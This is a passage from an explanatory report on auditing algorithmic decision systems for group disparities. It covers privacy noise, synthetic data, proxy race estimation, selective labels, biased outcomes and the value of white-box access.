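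Auditors who can query a model but have no records sometimes test it on people from another population. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on California census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in its predictions was about 1 percentage point among Californians. Estimates of that gap based on residents of other states were wrong by 13 points on average. In six states, including Utah and Nebraska, the error was large enough to lead the auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model.

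They also prove that, in the worst case, the error equals the statistical distance between the auditor's test population and the people the model is actually used on. Suppose a model treats all of a bank's real customers equally but discriminates completely against a kind of person the bank never serves. If such people make up 10% of the auditor's test population, the auditor will report a 10-percentage-point gap that no customer experiences.

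### Totals with added noise

In Scenario A, the auditee adds random noise to each cell of the confusion matrices before releasing them, to protect people's privacy. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that the released figures would be almost as likely if any one person were missing from the data. A smaller value of the parameter epsilon (ε) makes the guarantee stronger but adds more noise. With the method Zaccour and colleagues used, the typical error in each cell is about 1.4 ÷ ε people, or 3 people at an epsilon of 0.5 and 28 at 0.05.

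An error of 3 people barely matters in a group of thousands. The table compares the standard error from sampling with the one from noise, for the gap in flag rates in the recidivism data:

| People in the audit | Sampling error | Noise at ε = 0.5 | Noise at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,750 | 1.1 points | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points | 8.9 points |

When a group has a tenth as many people, the error from noise added for privacy is ten times as large, while the sampling error only roughly triples. Strong privacy protection therefore reduces accuracy only a little for large groups but a lot for small ones, such as older women from an ethnic minority.

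The simulation broadly agrees with this calculation. The researchers recommend an epsilon of at least 0.5 for totals based on 1,000 people, and consider 0.05 sufficient for more than 5,000. They add that at 0.5, even totals for 1,000 people are highly unlikely to mislead an auditor. But they report elsewhere that more than 10% of samples of this size reverse a 7-point gap even without noise, and if that figure is right, their claim cannot hold for small gaps.

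One table in the preprint also needs checking against the published version. For small gaps, it gives identical results for samples of 5,000 and 1,000 people in both datasets. The appendix repeats the figures for 1,000, so the rows for 5,000 are probably wrong.

Developers can also add privacy noise while training the model. When the researchers trained models this way on the recidivism data, accuracy fell from 67% to between 62% and 64%. The auditor's intervals were wider for the same number of records, and missing inputs distorted large gaps more than they did for ordinary models.

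### Why totals can beat records

Four numbers per group can produce a better estimate than thousands of damaged individual records. The statistical parity difference and the average odds difference depend only on those four numbers. In Scenario A, the auditee calculates the numbers from its complete file, with the real model's outputs, and then changes each number by a few people. An auditor with damaged records has to calculate the same numbers from fewer people, or from outputs that the real model never produced.

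Totals had an advantage in the simulation because they were intact while the individual records were damaged. A complete set of records would yield exactly the same four numbers, without noise. The advantage also holds only for a measure that both sides have agreed on in advance.

With only totals, the auditor also can't examine the breakdowns and alternative outcomes that individual records allow. The auditor could ask the auditee for more tables, but every new table about the same people weakens the privacy guarantee. Ten overlapping tables with an epsilon of 0.5 each can add up to an epsilon of 5. To keep the total at 0.5, the auditee would have to add ten times as much noise to each table.

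Zaccour and colleagues want organisations to publish totals as a minimum and to give auditors individual records as well. Anyone could use the totals to check for a gap, and an auditor who found one could use the records to look for its cause.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic data appears to offer the advantages of both. A program learns the statistical patterns in the real records and generates records of artificial people with similar patterns, which the auditor can freely divide into groups and compare. Zaccour and colleagues tested four such programs and used each to generate 100 synthetic audit files per dataset.

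None of the four synthetic data programs was reliable. PrivBayes, which includes differential privacy, produced results that suggested equal treatment whether the real gap was small or large. The other three (Gaussian Copula, CTGAN and CopulaGAN) showed a bigger gap when the real one was bigger, but always underestimated it. For large gaps, hardly any estimate from any program fell within the baseline interval.

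PrivBayes did well on one comparison, the difference in true positive rates in the small-gap recidivism data, where 84% of its estimates were within the baseline interval. This is no evidence that PrivBayes works, because a method that reports almost no gap for every system will be right about a system with almost no gap.

Raising epsilon from 1 to 5 made almost no difference, so noise is not the main reason PrivBayes failed. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs of this kind work. PrivBayes chooses a limited set of links between variables and, after accounting for those links, treats the variables as otherwise unrelated. If no chain of links connects race with the model's decision, the synthetic data will show no racial gap, whatever the real data contained. This could explain why the results for small and large gaps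 were identical.

Andrey and colleagues also explain why synthetic data can represent some groups worse than others. The limited set of links may be enough to describe one group but too simple for another. The program also has fewer records to learn from when a group is small, and the same amount of noise distorts that group's figures more. However, the effect of the noise depends on the program and sometimes favours the smaller group.

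### Studies that reach a more favourable verdict

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, recommend that auditors turn the real records into synthetic ones as soon as they receive them, and then delete the originals. Hackers could then steal only artificial data. They conclude that synthetic data generally preserves the differences between groups, but their results show large changes. These are some of the gaps between men and women for random forest models, with an epsilon of 1:

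| Dataset and measure | Gap in the real data | Gap in the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), share with a positive prediction | 19.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Adult (income), precision | 19.4 points | 3.2 points |
| COMPAS data, share with a positive prediction | 13.1 points | 8.1 points |
| COMPAS data, precision | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| COMPAS data, true positive rate | 1.8 points | 8.3 points |

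An auditor using the synthetic income data would have concluded that the model treated men and women almost equally. Synthetic data can also exaggerate a gap, as in the last row.

Yuan and Wang base their conclusion on the average error across six measures, which was below 10 points in all five of their experiments. This standard is too easy to meet. A file that showed no gap on any measure would have met it in four of the five experiments, because most of the real gaps were small.

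They also identify a weakness in the method. The program generates the synthetic people before the auditor runs the model on them, so it has no data on the model's decisions and cannot learn how those decisions relate to sex or race. The auditor's results therefore depend on whether the program happened to preserve the right combinations of inputs.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues avoid this problem. In their scheme, the auditee first runs its model on real records and then generates synthetic ones that include the decisions. They instruct the program to preserve the relationship between group, decision and outcome. With an epsilon of 10, the estimates were close to the true gaps for statistical parity and error rates. Accuracy fell with a smaller epsilon, and results on one dataset were unstable at intermediate values.

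This success is consistent with the Oxford simulation. A table of group, decision and outcome is the confusion matrix for each group, the same totals that worked well in Scenario A. The program that generates the synthetic records deliberately preserves this table, along with 12 randomly chosen pairs of variables. An auditor who wants to study a relationship outside those tables cannot be sure the synthetic records preserve it, and has gained little over someone who received the totals.

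An epsilon of 10 also gives weak protection. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also tested a simpler method, in which the auditee randomly changes some values in real records. According to their formula, an epsilon of 1 changes 27% of yes-or-no values, but an epsilon of 10 changes only about 5 in 100,000, so the auditor works with almost unaltered personal data. They compared their scheme with a weak alternative too, in which the auditor makes up profiles by choosing every characteristic at random.

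In *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness*, Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024) tested how well synthetic data from several programs worked for training and evaluating models. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the results showed some potential for fairness evaluation but differed greatly between programs.

Synthetic data that closely reproduces overall results may still be unreliable for some subgroups. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares a disease classifier's results on 16,761 real images and the same number of synthetic ones. Overall accuracy differed by 0.9 percentage points, and precision and similar measures by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Within subgroups, the reliability of the synthetic images depended on subgroup size. Disparity audits need subgroup figures, and auditors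 are often most concerned about the smallest subgroups.

Synthetic data can also make an audit look more precise than it is. If an auditor generated a million artificial people from 1,000 real ones, the usual formula would give a margin of error of a fraction of a percentage point. But every artificial record shares the errors of the program that generates the data, so generating more records does not remove them. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, cites research in which ordinary methods applied to synthetic data gave biased estimates and badly wrong confidence intervals.

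Before offering synthetic records, an auditee could calculate the gaps in both the real and the synthetic file and give the auditor the differences, along with the name of the program and the value of epsilon. The auditor would then know how far to trust those particular measures, though publishing exact gaps from the real file would weaken the privacy guarantee.

### What an honest auditee contributes

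All the errors in the Oxford simulation are accidental. The simulated organisation trains one model, applies it to everyone and passes on whatever data the test allows. A real auditee might deliberately leave out the records that reveal a gap.

Totals are especially vulnerable to falsification because the auditor cannot recount them. Scenario A's near-perfect scores therefore describe the effect of noise when the auditee calculates the totals and adds the noise honestly. Noise also makes it somewhat easier for a dishonest auditee to hide false figures, since the auditor expects small errors.

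Records make fabrication harder, but the organisation can still replace its model after the audit. Yan and Zhang's query method guards against this manipulation. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) analyses the worst case, in which the organisation can choose any new model that is consistent with the audit. Neither totals nor a one-off file of records would reveal the switch. To detect it, the auditor has to collect new decisions after the audit, preferably from the people who received them.

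## What if the records lack group membership or the true outcome?

Many audit files leave out either the person's group or what later happened to them. Race is missing for about 60% of the pymetrics applicants, and Barcelona Activa does not know how the candidates it passed over would have done in the job. Adding more records that lack the same field does not help, so the auditor has to guess the missing values, calculate the range of gaps between groups that fit the data, or collect new data.

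### Guessing race from a name and an address

US lenders generally may not ask people who apply for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators and researchers estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood and adjusts it for their surname:

P(race | surname, area) = P(surname | race) × P(race | area) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all races)

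The US Census Bureau publishes figures on the racial makeup of neighbourhoods and on surnames by race. Suppose a neighbourhood is 30% Black and 70% White, and 4 in 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in 1,000 White Americans have a certain surname. Multiplying each group's share of the neighbourhood by its surname rate gives 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012 for Black residents and 0.7 × 0.001 = 0.0007 for White residents. These add up to 0.0019, so the probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.0012 ÷ 0.0019, or 63%.

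The formula assumes that surname and address are independent among people of the same race, which is only roughly true. The census category "Asian" combines people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin, among others, who have different surnames and live in different places (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023, *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*). Relatives with the same surname also tend to live near each other. Even so, the probabilities are usually well calibrated, so that about 63% of the people given a 63% probability of being Black are Black.

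BISG needs a table of surnames by race, which rarely exists outside the United States. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. The lists alone would mislead, because a model's list of Asian surnames includes Lee, but most Florida voters called Lee are White or Black. The method therefore also compares where each type of name is common with where each group lives. It performed about as well as BISG on American voters and also worked for religious sects in Lebanon's voter register.

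### Random errors shrink the gap

Accurate probabilities do not guarantee an accurate disparity. Auditors often assign each person to their most probable group and then compare the groups as if the labels were correct. Suppose a system selects 30% of group A and 20% of group B. A fifth of the people labelled A belong to B, a fifth of those labelled B belong to A, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the system's decisions. The auditor will measure:

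- labelled A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%
- labelled B: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 22%

The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of A labels that are wrong − share of B labels that are wrong).

Chasalow and colleagues derive the same formula for people living in one area, assuming that the outcome does not depend on name among people of the same race there. The shrinkage occurs even if every BISG probability is exactly right, because the most probable label is still wrong for some people. A larger file would only make the auditor more confident in the 6 points. An auditor who knew the error rates could correct the estimate by dividing 6 by 0.6, but finding those rates requires a sample of people whose race is known.

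Assigning people to their most probable group also distorts estimates of group size. In Florida, where voters state their race when they register, this method overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Adding up the probabilities instead reduced the average error across five groups from 2.3 points to 1.0.

### Errors related to the decision can enlarge it

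Labelling errors are rarely random, because addresses correlate with income as well as race. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) explains the effect with two imaginary lenders. Each lender has 100 applicants from a richer neighbourhood, 70 in group A and 30 in group B, and 100 from a poorer one, 30 in group A and 70 in group B. The auditor knows only where the applicants live. The table adds a third lender, which treats the groups in the opposite way to the second.

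| | Lender that looks only at income | Lender that favours B | Lender that favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the richer area | A 100%, B 100% | A 70%, B 80% | A 80%, B 70% |
| Approval rate in the poorer area | A 0%, B 0% | A 20%, B 30% | A 30%, B 20% |
| True gap between A and B | 40 points | 10 points | 30 points |
| Gap using the most probable group | 100 points | 46 points | 54 points |
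| Gap using probabilities as weights | 40 points | 18 points | 22 points |

The auditor assigns each applicant to their most probable group, so everyone in the richer area is labelled as group A and everyone in the poorer area as group B. For the lender that looks only at income, this counts the 30 successful applicants from group B as members of A, and the 30 unsuccessful applicants from group A as members of B. The gap the auditor reports between groups is actually the gap between neighbourhoods.

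Weighting avoids some of this error. An applicant from the richer area counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B, and the auditor calculates each group's approval rate from these fractions. The result is exact for the lender that looks only at income. It is wrong for the others because it assumes that a lender treats neighbours from A and B alike. Chen and colleagues prove that in a large sample

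error in A's approval rate = −(average covariance between belonging to A and being approved, among people with the same proxies) ÷ (A's share of all applicants).

For the lender that favours A, the covariance in each area is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.021. Dividing this by A's share of all applicants, which is one half, gives 0.042, so the auditor's estimate of A's approval rate is 4.2 points too low. By the same reasoning, the estimate for B is 4.2 points too high. The auditor therefore estimates a gap of 21.6 points when the true gap is 30.

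Both patterns appear in real data. Chen and colleagues took about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicant's race, and estimated the racial gaps in approval from addresses alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Most applicants lived in areas where lenders approved White people more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, which makes weighting understate the gap.

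The overstatement grew when the researchers raised the threshold, labelling only people with a probability above 90% instead of 50%. The share of applicants without any label rose from 6.5% to 63%. An auditor without the true labels cannot tell which threshold is best. The error from weighting is easier to interpret, because an auditor with good reason to think that a lender favours A over B among people with the same proxies can treat the weighted gap as a minimum for the true gap.

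Algorithms are easier to audit than human decisions in one respect, because an algorithm usually gives the same output to everyone with the same inputs. If the proxies include all of those inputs, a person's group cannot affect the decision beyond what the proxies capture, so weighting is unbiased. But the auditor has to know how likely people with each combination of inputs are to belong to each group, and census tables of names and addresses do not contain that information.

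### Proxy race in insurance prices

Many audits put the guessed race into a regression, to see whether prices differ by race after accounting for age and other factors. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested this on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina who had reported their race. They gave each voter the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same postal area. They then guessed each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names. These are the differences from White voters' premiums, in dollars a month:

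| Group | Reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Guessed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

The middle column shows what the guessed labels would produce if the errors were unrelated to premiums among people of the same race. About 22% of the people labelled Black were White, so the labelled group's average premium would be only $2.08 above that of actual White voters. The people labelled White included 140,072 Black voters and 41,613 from the other groups, who together would raise that group's average by $0.37, reducing the difference for Black voters to $1.71.

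The gap with the guessed labels was twice as large as that, and 29% larger than the gap with reported race. The method relies on people's addresses, which also affect premiums. It is more likely to label people Black in areas with many Black residents, where premiums were also higher. After adjusting for age, sex, and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger with guessed race ($2.27) than with reported race ($1.74), although for Asian voters the two figures were almost identical, at about $1.18.

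The premiums in this experiment vary only by area, age and sex, so they may be more closely tied to addresses than an individual driver's real quotes are. The error in an audit of actual customers would therefore differ in size and possibly in direction.

Accuracy figures can make labels look better than they are. Xin and colleagues report an accuracy of 73.9% for Black voters, meaning that 73.9% of the people labelled Black had reported being Black. But of the 433,825 voters who had reported being Black, the method labelled only 65% correctly and labelled almost a third White.

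### Correcting the estimate

McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption behind weighting with a different one. They assume that among people of the same race who live in the same area, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. If so, differences between surnames reveal the difference between races. Suppose that in one area 80% of people with one surname are Black, and 20% of people with another are, and everyone else is White. A lender refuses 62% of applicants with the first surname and 38% of those with the second. The refusal rates for Black applicants (b) and White applicants (w) have to satisfy

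0.8b + 0.2w = 62% and 0.2b + 0.8w = 38%,

so b is 70%, w is 30% and the gap is 40 points. Their method, called BIRDiE, combines thousands of surnames in this way. They tested it on party registration in North Carolina, where the share of Democrats among Black voters was 54.6 percentage points higher than among White voters. The most popular method based on BISG put the gap at 24.1 points, and BIRDiE put it at 48.5.

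The assumption fails if the decision-maker reacts to names, so BIRDiE is a poor choice for auditing recruiters who read CVs. The assumption is more plausible for an algorithm that never receives the name, but it can still fail when categories are broad. For example, if a lender treats applicants of Indian and Chinese origin differently, surnames will be related to the outcome among Asian applicants.

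Another approach is to collect the true race of some people and learn how it relates to the decision. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024), in *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, add what they call context, meaning the outcome under study, to the information used to guess race. If lenders refuse Black applicants more often, a refusal makes it more likely that an applicant is Black. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants, and the auditor estimates that 25% of approved applicants and 50% of refused applicants are Black. Black people then make up 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30% of all applicants, and their approval rate is

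0.8 × 25% ÷ 30% = 67%.

The same calculation gives 86% for everyone else. The estimate is unbiased if the two estimated shares are correct on average, even when many individual guesses are wrong.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues tested two versions of the method, one on 1,459,501 mortgage records and the other on about 200,000 voters. Both were more accurate than standard BISG, whose errors were largest for minorities. But the researchers trained them on 70% of the mortgage records and half of the voter records, which included true race. An auditor with a million labelled records from the right population could calculate the gap directly. The method would be most useful to an auditor with only a few labelled records, and the experiments do not show how well it works in that case.

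Organisations often know group membership only for people who chose to state it. If those who answered resemble those who did not, the missing answers only make the sample smaller, but if they differ, the measured gap between groups among those who answered can be too large or too small. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tests both cases by deleting labels from complete data. It recommends that auditors report how much their results vary from run to run with complete labels, so that readers can distinguish the effect of missing labels from ordinary variation.

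### The range that proxies leave open

Without an added assumption or any labelled records, proxies usually give only a range of possible gaps between groups. Suppose an area has 100 applicants, 60 from group A and 40 from group B, and a lender approves 50 of them. If all 50 are from A, A's approval rate is 83% (50 ÷ 60) and B's is 0%. At the other extreme, the lender approves all 40 applicants from B and only 10 from A, so B's rate is 100% and A's is 17%. The gap could therefore be as large as 83 points in either direction.

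In general, if A makes up a share a of the people in an area and the lender approves a share p of them, A's approval rate is between

max(0, a + p − 1) ÷ a and min(a, p) ÷ a.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that when there are two groups, combining these limits across all areas gives the narrowest range the data allow. Every gap in that range is consistent with both the lender's records and the census, so even an infinite number of records would not narrow it. They derive similar ranges for true positive and true negative rates, for when the auditor knows the outcomes but not the groups.

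The ranges for the three imaginary lenders differ greatly:

| Lender | True gap | Gaps that fit the data |
|---|---|---|
| Looks only at income | 40 points | exactly 40 points |
| Favours B | 10 points | −14 to 94 points |
| Favours A | 30 points | −6 to 86 points |

The lender that looks only at income gave everyone in an area the same decision, so the data determine the gap regardless of who in the area belongs to which group. The range of possible gaps would also shrink to a single value if each area contained only one group. Proxies are therefore most informative when they predict either the decision or the group almost perfectly.

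Kallus and colleagues calculated the ranges for 14,903 American mortgage applications, using county, income or both as proxies. Every range contained both the true racial gap and zero, and adding income to county barely helped. Full BISG, which also uses surnames, might have done better, but the public data contain no surnames. Sampling error was small compared with the width of the ranges. The ranges based on income alone narrowed when the researchers assumed that, among applicants who received the same decision, each racial group's share changes only gradually with income. They could then tell that lenders approved White applicants more often than Black applicants or about equally often, but not how much the rates differed.

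Stronger proxies can settle the direction of a gap. The researchers also studied an algorithm that recommends a high or low dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two genes that affect the right dose are also closely linked to ancestry. Using these genes as proxies in data from 4,891 patients, the researchers found that the algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one. They could not determine the direction of the gap between Black and White patients, even after adding the patients' other medicines as proxies.

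Auditors can apply the same logic whenever the facts they need are in separate files. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculates every combined dataset consistent with both a company's internal records and public statistics, and reports that useful estimates are possible even when the two sources conflict slightly.

### Outcomes that exist for only some people

A lender finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it lends them the money. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, because they exist only for people who received one of the possible decisions. An auditor can still compare approval rates, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, but cannot calculate error rates. Suppose a lender has these records:

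| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 360 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 40 |
| Refused, outcome unknown | 400 | 600 |

The lender approved 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and 90% of the borrowers in each group repaid. The auditor also wants to know the true positive rate, the share of creditworthy applicants who got a loan. In A, 540 borrowers repaid, so the rate is 540 ÷ (540 + the number of refused applicants who would have repaid). That number is unknown, so the rate could be anywhere from 57% to 100%. For B, the range is 37.5% to 100%. Ten times as many applications with the same proportions would give the same ranges.

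Leaving out the refused applicants is worse, because everyone who remains got a loan and the true positive rate is then 100% in both groups, however the lender made its decisions.

An auditor can narrow the ranges by assuming that refused applicants would have repaid no more often than approved applicants in their group. The lower limits then rise to 60% and 40%, but the ranges still overlap. Under the stronger assumption that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with similar records, the auditor can train a model on the approved applicants and use it to fill in the missing outcomes. But a loan officer may have refused someone because of an interview or a document that is not in the file, and the model will then overestimate how often refused applicants would have repaid.

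Collecting new data would be more reliable. Suppose the lender gives loans to 100 randomly chosen refused applicants from each group, and 50 from A and 70 from B repay. This suggests that about 200 of the 400 people it refused in A, and 420 of the 600 in B, were creditworthy. The true positive rates are then 73% and 46%, each with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. However, 80 of the 200 loans default. The random sample of low-risk requests that the DWP sends to its staff serves the same purpose and costs less, since staff only have to check each request.

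### Using differences between judges

Courts cannot easily release defendants at random for an audit, but many assign cases to judges almost at random. Some judges release more people than others, so the courts learn the outcomes of some defendants whom a stricter judge would have detained.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to compare algorithms with judges. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and a stricter one releases 70. The comparison has three steps:

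1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released.
2. Have the algorithm detain the 20 it considers riskiest, which leaves 70.
3. Count how many of these 70 reoffended, and compare this with the number among the 70 whom the stricter judge released.

The outcomes are known for everyone in the comparison, and the two judges received similar cases. The method cannot test a policy of releasing more than 90% of defendants, and it leaves out the ten people the lenient judge detained and the algorithm might have released. To compare racial groups, the auditor also needs enough defendants from each group who appeared before lenient judges.

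Arnold, Dobbie and Hull go a step further in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). They use the differences between judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone. These invented figures for one group illustrate the idea:

| Share of defendants the judge releases | Share of released defendants who reoffend |
|---|---|
| 60% | 12% |
| 70% | 14% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 18% |

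If the pattern continued and a judge released the whole group, 20% would reoffend. The auditor can repeat the calculation separately for defendants the algorithm rates high risk and low risk, then fill in the confusion matrix for each racial group.

The last step, from 90% to 100%, is an assumption, because nobody observed whether the remaining tenth of defendants would reoffend if released. Without it, the auditor knows only that the share is between 16% (if none of them would reoffend) and 26% (if all of them would). The lenient judges' cases narrow this range, which would be 7% to 47% with only the strictest judge's cases. Both methods also require that judges affect reoffending only through the decision to release. If lenient judges also set looser conditions, for example, the differences between judges would partly reflect those conditions.

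### Outcomes that record other people's decisions

Records can be misleading even when they include an outcome for everyone. Audits of reoffending scores, including those in the COMPAS dispute, usually count someone as having reoffended if the police arrest them again. But re-arrest depends on where the police patrol and whom they stop, as well as on whether the person commits another crime.

Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 people, of whom 300 reoffend. The police catch 60% of the reoffenders in A and 40% of those in B, and arrest nobody else. An algorithm has flagged some people in each group as high risk:

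| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 300 |
| Re-arrested | 180 | 120 |
| Flagged | 400 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 200 | 150 |
| Flagged and re-arrested | 120 | 60 |
| Precision, measured by re-arrest | 30% | 30% |
| True precision | 50% | 75% |
| True false positive rate | 29% | 7% |

Flagged people in A reoffend much less often than flagged people in B, and people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in A as in B. But an auditor who uses re-arrests to check whether flags are equally accurate will find that the police re-arrested 30% of flagged people in both groups. The false positive rates measured by re-arrest do differ, at 34% in A and 16% in B, though the auditor may attribute this to more reoffending in A, because the re-arrest rate is higher there.

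More arrest records would repeat the same error. The auditor needs a second measure that depends less on the police, just as Obermeyer and colleagues needed chronic conditions as well as costs. Alternatively, the auditor can state how large the police bias would have to be to explain the whole difference in re-arrests. In this example, re-arrests are 1.5 times as common in A, so the two groups reoffend equally often if the police are 1.5 times as likely to catch a reoffender from A. Readers can then judge whether a bias of that size is plausible.

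The same problem affects any outcome that comes from an official's judgement. The DWP's fairness assessment treats a request as fraudulent when staff refuse it. If staff were more likely to refuse honest requests from foreign nationals, the model's flags for that group would look more accurate than they are.

### What more records can and cannot fix

| Problem | What more records of the same kind do | What else would help |
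|---|---|---|
| Some group labels are missing at random | Reduce the margin of error | Nothing else is necessary |
| All group labels are missing, but proxies exist | Locate the ends of the range more precisely, without narrowing it | Labels for a random sample, or an assumption about how proxies relate to decisions |
| Outcomes are missing for everyone who received one decision | Reduce chance error, but reveal nothing about the missing outcomes | Random approvals, or cases from more lenient decision-makers |
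| The recorded outcome is biased | Make the wrong answer look more certain | A different measure of the outcome, or an assumption about the size of the bias |

A small sample that includes the missing variable can give a more precise estimate of a disparity than a large file without it. For the imaginary lender that favours A, millions of records without race show only that the gap is between −6 and 86 points. A random sample of 1,000 applicants who state their race, with half in each group, would put the gap at about 30 points, give or take 6. However, some of the people the auditor asks will not answer, and those who do must still be close to a random sample.

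## When does an auditor need to see inside the model?

White-box access helps an auditor answer questions such as why the system refused a particular person. It would not supply any of these missing facts, because a lender's model contains neither the race of its applicants nor the repayments of people it refused.

### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that query access alone is not enough for a rigorous audit. They recommend white-box access and also what they call outside-the-box access, meaning the source code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's own tests. Many of their examples are generative models such as chatbots, and only some of their reasons apply to systems that score or sort people:

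| Argument for more access | Does it apply to a system that scores people? |
|---|---|
| Queries miss rare failures, which auditors find more easily with the model's internals | Hardly, for a gap between groups, because rare cases barely change an average |
| Training a model a little further can reveal dangerous knowledge that it normally does not show | No, because the concern is what the model could help someone do, not how it scores people |
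| Queries do not show which part of a system caused a result | Yes |
| Explanations of single decisions are often wrong if they rely on queries alone | Yes |
| Documentation, code and data help auditors trace a problem to its source | Yes, often without any need for the weights |

Casper and colleagues write that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. This objection is serious when a single failure matters, such as one prompt among billions that makes a chatbot give dangerous instructions, but much weaker when an auditor is measuring a gap between groups. If one applicant in 10,000 triggers an aberrant decision, the group's approval rate changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. With a random sample of 5,000 people per group, an auditor can measure the gap to within about 2 percentage points, whatever kind of model made the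 decisions. The auditor still has to assume that the sample is random and the answers are genuine.

Casper and colleagues point out that a system can also pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. A paired test can expose some of these systems, including the imaginary lender that approved 58% of both groups, without access to their internals.

The argument for seeing inside the model is stronger for single decisions. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than £20,000 or has lived at their address for less than two years. One applicant earns £18,000 and moved in a year ago, so she fails both tests. If the auditor changes only her income or only her time at the address, the model still refuses her. Changing one detail at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, when both do. An auditor who can read the rule sees both reasons at once. Without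 that access, the auditor could change details in pairs, but 20 inputs make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

Few models are as easy to read as this rule. In a logistic regression, the weights show how much each input adds to the score. For a neural network, auditors can calculate gradients, which measure how the score responds to a tiny change in each input. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a network's internal calculations are still imperfect.

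Many hiring systems discard candidates who fail a fixed requirement and then rank the rest. An auditor who sees only the final list cannot tell whether the requirement or the ranking produced a gap between groups. Testing the two steps separately would show which one did, but records of the stage each candidate reached might also be enough.

Documentation can be more useful than model weights for finding the cause of a gap. For example, an auditor can learn from one sentence that the hospital algorithm predicted costs. Records of the developer's choices also show whether the developer knew about a problem and how it responded.

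To prevent leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that a company could run the auditor's tools on its own servers, through an interface that does not release the weights. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They want every audit to state what access the auditor had, because readers cannot interpret the results otherwise.

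### Comparing access with queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model's internals improves an audit, compared with more queries or more computing power. Their experiment on gaps between groups had four steps:

1. Train 1,650 small neural networks on artificial data, adjusting the training so that some treat two groups much more unequally than others.
2. Submit between 4 and 100 queries to each network, half from each group.
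3. Train another network, called a probe, to estimate the gap from the queries and the responses. The probe learns from 1,155 of the networks, whose true gaps it receives.
4. Test the probe on networks it has not seen, and repeat the process with different resources.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only each network's predictions. Higher levels added the logits and then the hidden layers, which are the calculations between input and output. The researchers varied computing power by giving the probe between 500 and 200,000 adjustable parameters.

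| Change | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|
| More queries, with a probe of at least 10,000 parameters | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| A larger probe | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| More access to the model | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The gap is on a scale from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.04 is 4 percentage points. Access helped little because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, and the main problem is having too few of them.

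Even 100 queries is few for a real audit. With thousands, the outputs alone give a precise estimate, so access to internals would probably add even less. The probe also had the advantage of a thousand similar models with known gaps, which nobody can give a real auditor.

The result was different when the auditor had to detect substituted responses. Here the researchers trained 1,500 networks, and for each query the developer reported either the network's real response or its response to a different input. They scored the probe by how reliably it rated substituted responses as more suspicious than real ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

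With predictions alone, the probe scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the logit added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. Together they brought the score to about 0.69. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per network, and a larger probe rarely made a difference.

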